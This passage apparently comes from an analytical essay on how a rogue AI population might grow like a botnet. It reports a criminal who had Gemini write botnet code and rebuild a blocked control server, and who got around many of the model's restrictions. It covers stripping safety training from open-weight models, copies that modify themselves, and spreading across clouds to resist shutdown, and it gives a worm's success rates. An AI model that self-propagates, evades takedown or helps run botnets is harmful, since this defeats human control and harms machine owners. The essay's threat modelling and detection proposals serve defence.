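Botnets grew largely because people worked on them. Reportedly, only one of the three people behind Aisuru looked for new security flaws. A rogue AI population could assign a thousand copies to that search, and every improvement in the model would make them better at it.

AI already does much of this work for some criminals. *Six Minutes to Compromise*, a report by the security company TrendAI, describes 200 logs of one criminal's conversations with Google's Gemini from spring 2026. He ran a botnet of eight computers in a dental clinic. He gave instructions in ordinary Russian and wrote 11% of the text, while the AI wrote all the code and ran the servers. When security software began to block his control server, the AI set up a new one in six minutes, although reconnecting the bots took a few more hours.

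The case still depended on a person to decide what to do. Gemini also refused to build a self-spreading program, even though the man had gotten around many of its other restrictions. A population running open-weight models might not face such refusals, because anyone who controls the machine can remove or bypass the model's safety training.

This blurs the distinction between passive growth and the operator's work. Copies that switch to a better model become more skilled, but others produced that skill. One workable rule is to call growth passive while the copies keep using the same methods, and active once they use their extra capacity to find new ways into machines or to improve themselves. *The next ecology* predicts active growth. A copy with its own server could create altered versions of itself and keep the ones that do best.

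The two kinds of growth would then reinforce each other. Better public models would give the population more capacity, some of which it could use to gain machines. Botnets had only a weak version of this loop, since a bigger botnet earned more money but didn't make its operators cleverer. Switching models could make the copies more skilled but also change their goals.

An AI population could also recover from takedowns faster than Aisuru's operators, who needed up to four weeks in 2026. *On the Loose* describes groups of agents that combine models from several developers and spread across dozens of cloud companies, so that no single company could shut them down. Guan and colleagues note that a worm running local models doesn't depend on any AI company and could also steal access to commercial models. Moving between providers would help the population keep its capacity but wouldn't add to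 it.

### Observations that would tell the cases apart

If a rogue AI population appeared, the following measurements would show which kind of growth was taking place.

| Measurement | Passive growth | Active growth | Effective suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of machines | level | rising | falling |
| Work per machine | rises after new chips or models come out | rises at other times too | rises too slowly to offset lost machines |
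| Ways into machines | the same as before | new ones appear | owners close the old ones |
| Different populations | improve at about the same time | one pulls ahead | all shrink |
| Earnings after upkeep | level or rising | rising | close to zero |

The timing of improvements would be especially useful for finding their cause. If several unrelated populations improved within weeks of a new open-weight model's release, the model would be the likely cause. A sudden rise in only one would point to a new flaw or technique, as with Aisuru in 2025. Researchers could look for both patterns with decoy computers that appear to have a good GPU and weak security. The decoys would record how often copies broke in, which method they used and which model they installed. Decoys identified the variants of Mirai similarly, but these decoys would miss a population that ran only on rented machines.

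Researchers could run one experiment without a rogue population. Guan and colleagues plan to publish their test network of 33 machines and give vetted researchers access to the worm. Clark calculates that about 37% of the worm's attacks succeeded from start to finish, the product of its success rates for finding the weakness (80%), exploiting it (53%) and installing a copy (88%). Clark suggests using this rate to test future open-weight models.

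In about two thirds of the failures at the exploitation stage, the worm chose a suitable method but wrote faulty code. If a better model eliminated all of these failures, the exploitation success rate would rise from 53% to 84% and the overall success rate to about 59%. The worm would then need 1.7 attempts per captured machine instead of 2.7. Even a perfect overall success rate would be only 2.7 times the original. Speed could improve more, because faster chips would shorten every request to the model.

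However, the improvement may not come mainly from a better model. Guan and colleagues found that a small model became dangerous mainly because they had built good tools and instructions around it, which in a botnet would be the operators' work. Researchers could separate the two effects by testing a new model with the old tools, then the old model with new tools, against the same 33 machines.
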